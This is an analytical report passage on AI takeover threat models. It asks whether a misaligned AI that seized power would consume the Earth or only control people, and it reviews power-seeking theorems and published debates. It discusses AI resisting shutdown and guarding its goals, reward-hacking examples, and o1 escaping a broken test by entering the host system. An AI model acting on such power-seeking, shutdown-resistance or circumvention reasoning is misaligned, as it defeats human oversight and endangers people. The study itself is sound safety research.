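The orthogonality thesis gives only weak support to the premise that an AI would be indifferent. Bostrom said in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, so it leaves open how often people would build an indifferent AI, though he thought simple goals would be technically easier to build than human-like ones. The claim that an AI would have the power to take resources needs its own argument, so *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, has a separate premise that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.

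### A universe divided into regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked exactly when an agent would leave people alone. They divide the universe into n regions, one of which contains people. At each time step, the agent chooses an action aᵢ in each region i. That action and the region's current state sᵢ together determine the region's next state.

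The agent also has a set of resources, R, which it divides among the regions. It can't use the same resource in two places at once. The resources Rᵢ that it puts into region i determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns a set of resources, which we can write as Fᵢ. At the next step the agent has everything it left idle plus everything the regions returned:

R(next) = (R − all the resources it allocated) ∪ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

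Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter. For example, the model can represent space travel by making the agent's actions in distant regions have no effect until the agent has obtained and used the resources needed for a spacecraft.

The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the feasible strategy that gives the largest sum of utilities across regions. Because the utilities are added together, what happens in one region doesn't change how much the agent values what happens in another. Regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them.

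Four definitions do most of the work:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region.
- A *null action* produces no new resources, so Fᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that always returns at least what the agent put in (Fᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ) and at some point returns something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.
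- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle or has already assigned to that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since panels take energy to make but later return it. Strictly, each action has to return the resources put into it, so the example works only if a time step is long enough for the panels to generate the energy used to make them.

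**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal strategies, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

The proof adds the cheap lunch to a strategy that takes nothing from region i. The agent loses no resources that it needed elsewhere, and the changes in region i don't affect its utility, so the new strategy is just as good as the old one. This result is weak because the agent might do equally well by leaving people's resources alone.

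**Theorem 2.** Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies what the agent needs for a strategy b in the other regions with U(b) > u. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

Now the agent has a positive reason to take something, and indifference gives it no reason to refrain.

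**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region i, but only up to a limit. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in its utility between the region's best and worst possible states. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if U(b) > u + Δuᵢ.

An agent that takes the resources gets at least U(b) + min Uᵢ, while one that doesn't gets at most u + max Uᵢ. Since max Uᵢ = min Uᵢ + Δuᵢ, the theorem's condition guarantees that the first total is larger. An agent's concern for a region can therefore keep it from taking anything only if that concern is at least as large as the gain available elsewhere.

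Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics isn't difficult and that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are also weaker than the story about supercomputers, because a non-null action can be tiny. An AI that picked one apple and left the rest of the Earth alone would satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2, so the step from taking something to taking everything requires a separate argument.

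### Four bits of humanity

Benson-Tilsen and Soares take that step in a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. In each step, it can burn at most one bit and change at most one bit per region, but it can take many steps. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight.

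Suppose the human region is 1011 and has weight 0, and the only other region is 0000 and has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves people alone, it has to burn two of the bits in the other region to change the remaining two into 1s, and it ends with a utility of 2. If it burns all four human bits, it gets enough energy to turn the other region into 1111, for a utility of 4.

The table adds two cases in which the agent cares about the human region, and two strategies that then become attractive:

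| Strategy | Human region ends as | Other region ends as | Utility at weight 0 | At weight 0.5 | At weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn all of the human region | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Burn half of it | XX11 | X111 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Leave it alone | 1011 | XX11 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Add a 1 to it | 1111 | XX10 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

At weight 0.5, the agent values a human 1 half as much as a 1 anywhere else, which is much more concern for people than the paperclip story assumes. It still ranks burning everything and burning half equally, and prefers both to leaving people alone, so it takes at least half of what people have.

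We can check this against Theorem 3. The human region's resources raise the utility available elsewhere from 2 to 4, a gain of 2. The region can end with between zero and four 1s, so at weight w its final state can change the agent's utility by up to 4w. The theorem applies when 4w is less than 2, so it covers weights below 0.5. But the agent still burns half the region at every weight between 0.5 and 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for an agent to take resources but not necessary.

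At weight 2 the agent stops burning the human region, but it still burns bits elsewhere to get rid of the region's only 0. If the people there liked 1011 as it was, perhaps because they kept their food in the 0, the agent's strong concern for 1s wouldn't help them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that real human preferences are complicated enough for something like this to happen to us. That is a further assumption about people and AIs, which the Bit Universe illustrates but can't support.

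### Whether there is enough elsewhere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI with abundant resources elsewhere would still have reason to take the Earth's if doing so gained it more than it used up. They were replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

Suppose the Bit Universe has a million other regions instead of one, all of them 0000 and all with weight 1. An agent that leaves people alone gets a utility of 2,000,000, and an agent that also burns the four human bits gets 2,000,002. The gain from burning the human bits is still 2, as it was with one other region, so an agent that cares nothing for people will still burn them.

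The result depends on the agent having a linear goal, for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and on its being completely indifferent to people. The gain from taking the resources is only one millionth of the agent's total utility, so an agent that gave people even a slight weight in its overall plans might spare them.

For the real Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass. The biomass again holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so the surface is more valuable in the long run as a place to collect it. If a solar collector took about 290 days to generate the energy used to build it and its share of the factories, and lasted 20 years, it would generate about 25 times that energy. That would leave plenty for other uses,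 at least once nobody can sabotage the panels.

Abundant resources in space might still give people some time. Even if Earth's resources were easy to take, taking them could conflict with the AI's other work, and an AI with only a few thousand robots might get more from them in the asteroid belt than on Earth. But the robots could build more robots, so the shortage wouldn't last. An AI that started on Earth would probably use the nearest sunlight first anyway.

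In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with people only while it would gain more from trade than from force, so trade protects people much better before a takeover than after one.

### How far an AI would go

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that theorems like these don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power or resources would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue them. A much stronger claim is that those agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

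Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that an AI would consume the Earth must show that it has no comparable scruples, or that its scruples are too weak to stop it.

He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, because agents that care nothing for humanity won't treat it well, just as he grinds coffee beans without worrying about their welfare. Theorem 3 applies to agents that do care, but he argues that it no longer addresses the original claim, which was about which goals AIs would pursue. It is instead about trading off one region's resources against another's, which moral philosophers have long discussed in connection with nations, generations and species.

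The best reply to his point about degree, from a footnote that Bostrom wrote 12 years earlier, is that even a very modest goal can lead an AI to acquire resources without limit. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check again and again that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI will go on checking forever if it has nothing better to do and using the resources sacrifices nothing it cares about.

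The reply works only if the agent has no reason at all against taking the resources. Suppose the other region in the Bit Universe starts as 1110, so that one unit of energy is enough to finish it. The agent then has a reason to burn one human bit, but no reason to burn or spare the other three. Even the smallest cost or faintest scruple would lead it to spare them. Bostrom's footnote likewise assumes that acquisition has no relevant cost to the agent. It shows that an AI doesn't need a greedy goal to consume the planet, but it doesn't show that scruples as weak as most people's would fail to stop it.

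Thorstad's doubts about whether an AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity bear mostly on the probability of takeover, since an AI that has taken over has, by definition, gone that far. A similar doubt applies after takeover, because an AI might be willing to seize control but unwilling to destroy everyone's farmland.

### Where the indifference would come from

Thorstad objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight for the human region in the Bit Universe. Human designers would naturally want a high weight, and he thinks they could easily set one. The theorems would then predict that the agent moves resources *into* the human region.

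This would be a strong objection if designers wrote an AI's goals down as a list of weights. They train modern systems instead, and Thorstad himself stresses that what training rewards can differ from what a system learns to optimise internally. He uses this to argue that advanced AIs will have richer minds than simple models suggest. But it also means that designers can reward concern for people and get something else. This report is also about AIs whose goals their developers didn't intend, so we can't assume that the developers' wishes determined the weights.

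But an AI that doesn't end up with the intended weight won't necessarily have a weight of zero. An AI that had learned a distorted version of human concern would still not be indifferent. It might behave like the agent with weight 2, which rearranged people's lives but didn't use them as fuel.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in these theorems have no morality. Existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments, so he thinks we can't assume that a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. Bostrom would answer that an agent can understand a reason without acting on it. He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent could have while caring only about pi. Thorstad accepts that one could argue for AIs without moral motivation, but wants to see the argument. He seems right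 to ask for it, because the orthogonality thesis is only that such an AI is possible, and the theorems assume that it exists.

An AI's behaviour during a takeover would be some evidence about its moral motives. They would probably be weaker if it had deceived its developers and overthrown their governments. Thorstad anticipates this argument and replies that imperfect moral motivation isn't enough, since nearly everyone has it, including him.

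### Whether the agent is too simple

Thorstad's "wise fool problem" is that these arguments require an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to reasons against doing so. The agent in the Bit Universe certainly looks like such an AI, since it only counts 1s.

This objection applies less to the theorems than to the example, because the theorems place no limit on how sophisticated the agent's utilities for the other regions can be. Theorem 2 would apply to an AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with original symphonies as much as to one that wanted paperclips, provided it was indifferent to the Earth and could use the Earth's energy. The argument also doesn't depend on foreseeing the AI's plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the AI to a powerful chess program, which you can predict will win even if you can't predict its next move.

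The model leaves out any rule about means. The agent ranks only the final states of the regions, so it has no natural way to hold that it must never kill people, whatever the benefits. Many people hold rules like this, and Thorstad suggests building them into AIs. He also suggests bounded utilities, risk aversion, and a method that uses human opinion. In this method, the AI would estimate γ, the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and either multiply the act's utility by γ or γ², or ignore any act for which γ fell below some threshold.

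Suppose the AI estimates γ at 0.01 for stripping the Earth and at 1 for leaving it alone. In the original example, stripping the human region is now worth 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, against 2 for sparing it, so people are safe. They are just as safe in the universe with a million other regions, where stripping the human region adds almost nothing. But if the Earth were the AI's only way into space, using it might be worth a billion times as much as sparing it, and multiplying by 0.01 wouldn't stop the AI from using it. The threshold would still work in that case, as long as the AI estimated γ honestly and didn't try to change people's opinions.

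Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that designers could avoid the danger by building agents that don't maximise anything, or by giving them the right goals. But they are wary of easy fixes, because an agent that only has to reach a certain level of utility might do so by building a second, powerful agent that has no such limit. Thorstad answers that anyone who thinks the simple solutions would fail has to argue for that, and the theorems don't supply the argument.

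This dispute matters less once an AI has taken over, though, because a safeguard that worked would usually have prevented the takeover. The exceptions are safeguards that partly work, such as a bounded utility function that didn't stop the AI from seizing power but leaves it with little use for a whole planet.

### Indifference and power

The theorems prove that an agent will take resources from people if it is indifferent to them, has the power to take what it likes, and can use what it takes. They don't prove that any AI will be indifferent or powerful enough.

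Several of the model's assumptions make the agent powerful. People are part of a region's state, so they never fight back unless somebody builds their resistance into how that region responds. The agent knows what every action will do and can find the best possible strategy. It is also outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can switch it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list the agent's unlimited foresight and its separation from the environment as weaknesses of the model to fix. Bostrom writes that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to do it or that face rivals of similar strength.

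Taking over would give a single AI most of the power it lacked, but would not make it indifferent or give it an endless use for resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines what an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. On Thorstad's reading, such agents favour keeping their options open and their goals intact, among other things, but not accumulating resources as such.

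Suppose, again only for illustration, that 60% of the AIs that could take over were completely indifferent, and that 70% of those had goals for which more resources were always useful. This argument would then put the probability of conversion after takeover at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, slightly below 50%. AIs that cared somewhat about people but stripped the planet anyway, like the agent with weight 0.5, would raise that figure. The other 30% of indifferent AIs might do almost anything with the Earth, including leaving it alone, because once they had achieved their more limited goals, they would gain nothing by converting it.

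## Goals that lead to control without consumption

An AI can want power over the Earth without having much use for the Earth's matter. Power lets it stop people from switching it off, changing its goals or building a rival, and none of this requires changing the planet much. It would have a reason to consume the planet only if it wanted something that takes a planet's worth of material or energy.

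### What the theorems about options prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorems about power-seeking. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each one. For every step it has to wait, it multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient. They define the power of a state s as

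POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward the agent gets whatever it does next, and the factor in front keeps the total bounded as γ approaches 1. So a state gives an agent power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

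In the paper's running example, the agent makes an irreversible choice to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. The right-hand room has two states where the agent can stay indefinitely. The left-hand room has only one, though the agent can also alternate between that state and another. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each of the two states on the right where the agent can stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, going left for about 29% and shutting down for about 24%.

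The theorems don't require the rewards to be random in this way. If some assignment of rewards makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes right better. So of all the ways to assign the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour right as favour left. By a similar argument, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given dead end. Shutdown is usually a dead end, so for most reward functions such an agent would prevent people from shutting it down if it could.

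That gives an AI a reason to take the off switch away from people, but not to take their farmland. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that they offer no extended argument for this step. One of Turner and colleagues' own examples suggests the opposite. A robot crossing a room would reduce its later options by breaking a vase there, so most optimal policies avoid breaking it straight away. Many things on Earth are also easier for an AI to destroy than to restore. An AI that took control but left the Amazon intact would keep the option to convert it to other uses later, and it couldn't easily undo the conversion.

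An agent can't keep its options open forever, though, because options are worth having only if it eventually uses one. A tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the Earth's matter include a rainforest. If every arrangement counted as a separate state with its own reward, the same kind of counting would imply that most agents end up converting the planet.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with this kind of counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Adding a Dreamland would then be an easy way to make AIs harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, but that means giving up on predicting behaviour by counting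 states. The same problem arises with arrangements of the Earth's matter. An AI calculating pi might well convert the planet, but it would do so for the computing power and would hardly care how many other arrangements there were.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow makes even fewer assumptions. He gives an agent called Sia random desires by assigning every possible world a random degree of desirability, and he expects no world to be better than any other. He assumes that Sia picks the act with the highest expected desirability. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to pick either. Gallow finds only three biases in her choices, and they appear only when she has at least three options or makes several decisions in a row.

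Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one world is as good or bad as that world, while an act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds has the average value of those worlds. The predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. She also tends to keep her desires, because a future self with different desires would often choose something she likes less. She tends to favour choices that allow more choices later, too. If she can take one of ten prizes, offered one a day, the first has only a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

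Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards survival. Suppose an AI called Sia can either accept safety, which leaves her no further choices, or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again each time she survives. She is biased towards options that give her further choices, so she is more likely to play.

Random desires don't make Sia more likely to seek resources, partly because she can have desires about her own acts as well as their results. If she is calculating pi, she may prefer not to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, and random desires are as likely to include that preference as the opposite one. It is unclear whether anyone would build an AI with desires like that. In an online reply to a critic, Gallow agrees that the way he assigns probabilities to desires is the part of his argument to challenge, but asks what distribution the critic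 would use instead.

The biases Gallow does find fit control better than consumption. An AI that wants to keep its desires has to stop people from changing them, which doesn't involve building on their land. But even the case for control is shaky. Gallow points out that a plan to eliminate humanity could leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded, although this would matter much less after a takeover. He also points out that a future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on an AI.

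*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI that left the planet alone for a century could still change its goals and want to use the planet for something.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something extra, and it is almost certain to do so if the position offers extra in every direction. Survival fits this well, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcomes as a dead one. Tarsney calls the link to resources more tenuous,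 because it takes a lot of idealisation to suppose that money or energy helps with *every* possible end.

His strongest conclusion is that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had serious downsides for them. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, including one in which nobody touches the Earth. The result therefore does not establish what the agent would do to the planet.

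Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that predicts what random agents choose can rank every pair of positions, because agents want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally prefers the first, where it is certain of a good result instead of having an 11/12 chance. This agent mainly wants a veto. An AI with a veto over human affairs would have taken a great deal of power, but it might need very little matter to keep it.

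### Goals that can be finished

For an indifferent AI with a linear goal, control is only a step towards using everything. An AI with a bounded goal can have a strong reason to take control but little reason to consume the Earth. Suppose an AI wants to complete one project, such as a mathematical proof, and there is a 10% chance that people will stop it. If taking control reduces the chance of failure to one in a million, control is worth about a tenth of the goal's value. Consuming the Earth could then add at most a millionth of the goal's value.

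The main objection, familiar from Bostrom's 32 paperclips, is that an AI can never be quite certain of success, so it will keep using resources to make failure slightly less likely. But suppose that turning the planet into sensors, backups and guards would raise the probability of success from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. The gain is

0.9999999 − 0.999999 = 0.0000009, or 9 × 10⁻⁷

of the goal's value, about 110,000 times less than the AI gained by taking control. Any larger cost would stop it. It would be enough for the AI to care about the biosphere a millionth as much as it cares about the goal, or to see a one-in-a-million risk that the construction work would ruin the project. The tiny gains don't add up to much either, since going all the way from 0.999999 to certainty is worth only a millionth of the goal.

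The objection still holds if the AI has no competing concern, as in the paperclip case, or if its success is far from certain. An AI that faces a powerful rival might raise its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99 by converting the planet, and only a strong competing concern would outweigh that gain.

The most dangerous bounded goals are those that must stay achieved for a very long time. Suppose an AI wants a statue to stand for a million years, and the statue has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year. It has only a 37% chance of lasting. If planet-sized defences cut the yearly risk to one in ten million, the chance rises to 90%, a gain of more than half the goal's value. An AI that only wanted to finish building the statue would be safer for people.

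### Impatience, tasks, places and rules

An AI that strongly discounts the future has less reason to build factories that build more factories. If industry doubles every year, reinvesting output for a year instead of using it is worthwhile only if the AI values a unit of output next year more than half as much as a unit now. If industry takes ten years to double, a discount rate of about 7% a year would make expansion pointless. But an impatient AI also has less reason to attempt a takeover that takes years to prepare, and if it had power anyway, it might use up whatever resources were nearest.

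Some goals are limited to a single task. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or repurposing your atoms would only delay the milk, so she has no reason to consume the Earth or control you, unless you are in her way. This is largely because she wants the milk to arrive quickly. If she only wanted it to arrive eventually, she would have time to try to make certain that it did.

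A goal confined to one place protects the Earth only if that place is the Earth and the AI wants it to be roughly as it is now. An AI that wanted to restore the climate of 1850 would have strong reasons to control people's farms, power stations and aircraft, and good reasons to leave the forests standing. Gallow also mentions an AI that wants to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. That goal is just as local, but achieving it would destroy everything on the surface.

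Other AIs might follow rules that forbid certain acts, however useful those acts are. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to power-seeking would stop an AI from seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. An AI that has taken over can't have had a strict and effective rule against doing so. It might still have a rule against killing, which it could follow by gaining power through persuasion or by making itself indispensable. Such a rule would stop it from heating the surface to 47 °C while people lived there, but it could still move them into shelters and then heat the surface.

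### Goals about people

An AI whose goal is about people usually needs some people to exist. That makes extinction less likely, but it also gives the AI a reason to control them. In what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an AI satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent behind it, and people often survive under its control.

An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes his examples. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI can paralyse their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. In each case people lose control of their faces or minds, but nobody dies and the planet need not change much.

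*Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists perverse instantiation among failures that involve human extinction. But in the examples about making people smile, people wired into permanent bliss lose their future without dying. The EA Forum calls these failures existential catastrophes, which fits those examples better.

Thorstad quotes a more violent example by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A superintelligence has to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test treatments on them. This AI needs patients, unlike the optimiser that only had to eliminate cancer, so a small difference in how a goal is worded could determine whether humans are subjugated or go extinct.

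Goals about people can threaten the planet too. An AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would have a linear goal, which would give it a reason to breed as many people as the Earth's resources could support and to house them using as few resources as possible. It would both convert the planet and subjugate people. A goal about the people already alive is bounded, at least in numbers, so the AI would have much less use for the rest of the planet.

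### Which of these goals an AI that took over would have

Goals that leave the Earth intact could be common among misaligned AIs but uncommon among those that take over. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 70% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. An AI with a bounded goal and a 90% chance of achieving it peacefully would lower its odds by trying. An AI whose goal is linear in resources would have much to gain, because it could otherwise expect only a tiny share of the resources within reach.

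Suppose that 80% of misaligned AIs have bounded goals and 20% have linear ones. If 10% of the bounded AIs and 60% of the linear ones attempt a takeover, and all attempts are equally likely to succeed, AIs with linear goals would carry out 0.12 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 60%, of the successful takeovers, despite being only a fifth of misaligned AIs. This overrepresentation would shrink if takeover became easy and safe, because bounded AIs would then risk little by trying.

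Nobody knows the real proportions. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real goals won't be random. Thorstad reviews how training can still go wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A third learned to harvest trees where there were many, then deforested other environments. These examples don't favour either outcome, because the bucket is a small case of perverse instantiation and the tree-cutting is a small case of consumption.

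Thorstad stresses that many such examples come from very simple systems and that none comes close to showing a goal that would lead to disaster. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He expects broader training to reduce these errors. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is only weak evidence about what a much more capable AI would do with real power. Developers can simulate a takeover in training, but they can't let an AI practise actually ruling the world, so a successful takeover would put it in the sort of new situation where its goals might generalise badly.

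Training on a wide range of tasks may also produce an AI with several goals, and which of them dominates can change as it gains resources. Suppose 99% of what an AI cares about is bounded and 1% is linear. While resources are scarce, the bounded goals can dominate its behaviour. After a takeover it could satisfy them, and the linear goal would then be its main reason to use anything more. Whether it then converted the Earth would depend on whether its bounded goals included leaving the Earth, or the people on it, alone.

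## What it would cost to spare people, and whether slight concern would pay it

An AI with a linear goal might still spare people if it also cared about them slightly, enough to spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping them alive. Researchers disagree sharply about whether this is likely. People on both sides expect an AI that has taken over to kill everyone if it is completely indifferent to them, but they dispute whether a misaligned AI would be completely indifferent and how much concern it would need in order to spare people.

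### Why an indifferent AI would not stop at the Sun

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would freeze the Earth without touching it. He is answering people who expect an AI to ignore the Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere. The Sun is an obvious target because, according to *On Eating the Sun*, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Soares also argues that the AI would take the biosphere, for the reason he and Benson-Tilsen gave in their reply to Tipler.

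Soares adds that burning the biosphere might speed up the AI's work and let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of reach. The biosphere stores only about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a week, so burning it might put an AI that was short of energy about a week ahead. Roughly a twentieth of a galaxy moves out of reach each week. That is still billions of stars, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to give them up.

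Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) calculates that the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a gap for it in a Dyson sphere would give up that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

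Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Economists have shown that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at making everything. But that doesn't mean people could use $77 worth of sunlight to make something an AI values more than what the AI could make with it.

He also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of a few gigawatts. One of his answers is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies also train AIs to be persistent. When OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a computer, a fault in the test kept the target from starting. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. But an AI with a bounded goal could be just as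 persistent in finishing a task.

His more technical answer is that training will probably produce a goal with many pieces, perhaps a hundred, and that at least one is likely to be something the AI can always satisfy a little better by using more energy. This is a good reason to expect that the AI will never have all the energy it can use. But one of a hundred miscellaneous pieces might well be about people.

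Soares accepts that an AI that cared about people would spare them, just as people still keep horses because some people like them. But he thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and thinks its goals through, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He doesn't argue for this at length in the essay, but refers readers to the orthogonality thesis and to the "fragility of value", the idea that a goal that leaves out one part of what people value could lead to a future they would find worthless.

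### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on Soares's essay that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of this would come from saved time, because keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's industry. He guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that burning the biosphere would matter little by comparison. He also thought pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

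If so little is at stake, even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would matter more to the AI than the resources. Christiano compared this with how people behave, since they would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources (about $100 a year) on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research are similar. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more, but probably still less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

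We can check these figures against the work of the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe anything leaving the Earth now could ever reach. Light leaving today could reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, that distance shrinks by about one light-year each year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about

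3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in five billion. Ord puts the number of galaxies in the sphere at about 20 billion and the annual loss at about three. The table uses these rounded figures, so its two columns of losses don't match exactly.

| Delay | Share of cosmic resources lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 trillionth | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths | 0.25 |
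| 1 year | 0.2 billionths | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 billionth | 15 |
| 100 years | 20 billionths | 300 |

Greenblatt's estimate holds up well, since even a year's delay would lose the AI much less than a billionth of the available resources. Ord finds that the fraction lost is much the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but a star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so this increases the loss by at most about half.

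The estimate of a month is less secure. Suppose that an AI's industry doubles every year, and that it stops expanding on Earth once waste heat has warmed the planet by 4 degrees. If its industry in space is then a thousandth the size of its industry on Earth, it needs ten doublings, or ten years, to catch up. Factories on Earth could help, so ten years is an upper limit in this example. A month is easier to believe if industry doubles in days or weeks. But even with a ten-year delay, the AI would lose only two billionths of cosmic resources, so Greenblatt could be wrong about the delay by a factor of a hundred without changing the argument much.

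Nearly all of the AI's loss from sparing people would come from delay. Ord estimates that there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars within reach, so the AI would lose almost nothing by giving people the Sun forever, compared with what it would lose by waiting a month. Uploads would also need only a tiny share of those stars. A trillionth of them is at least a billion stars, far more than eight billion uploads could need, so Greenblatt's figure makes sense only as the loss from a delay of a day or two.

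An AI might also have its own reasons to wait. Ord points out that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if this made its spacecraft even one part in five billion faster, and the same reasoning applies to a patient AI. If it planned to spend several years improving its probes anyway, it might be able to keep the Earth livable during that time without extra delay.

### A slight preference or a slight share

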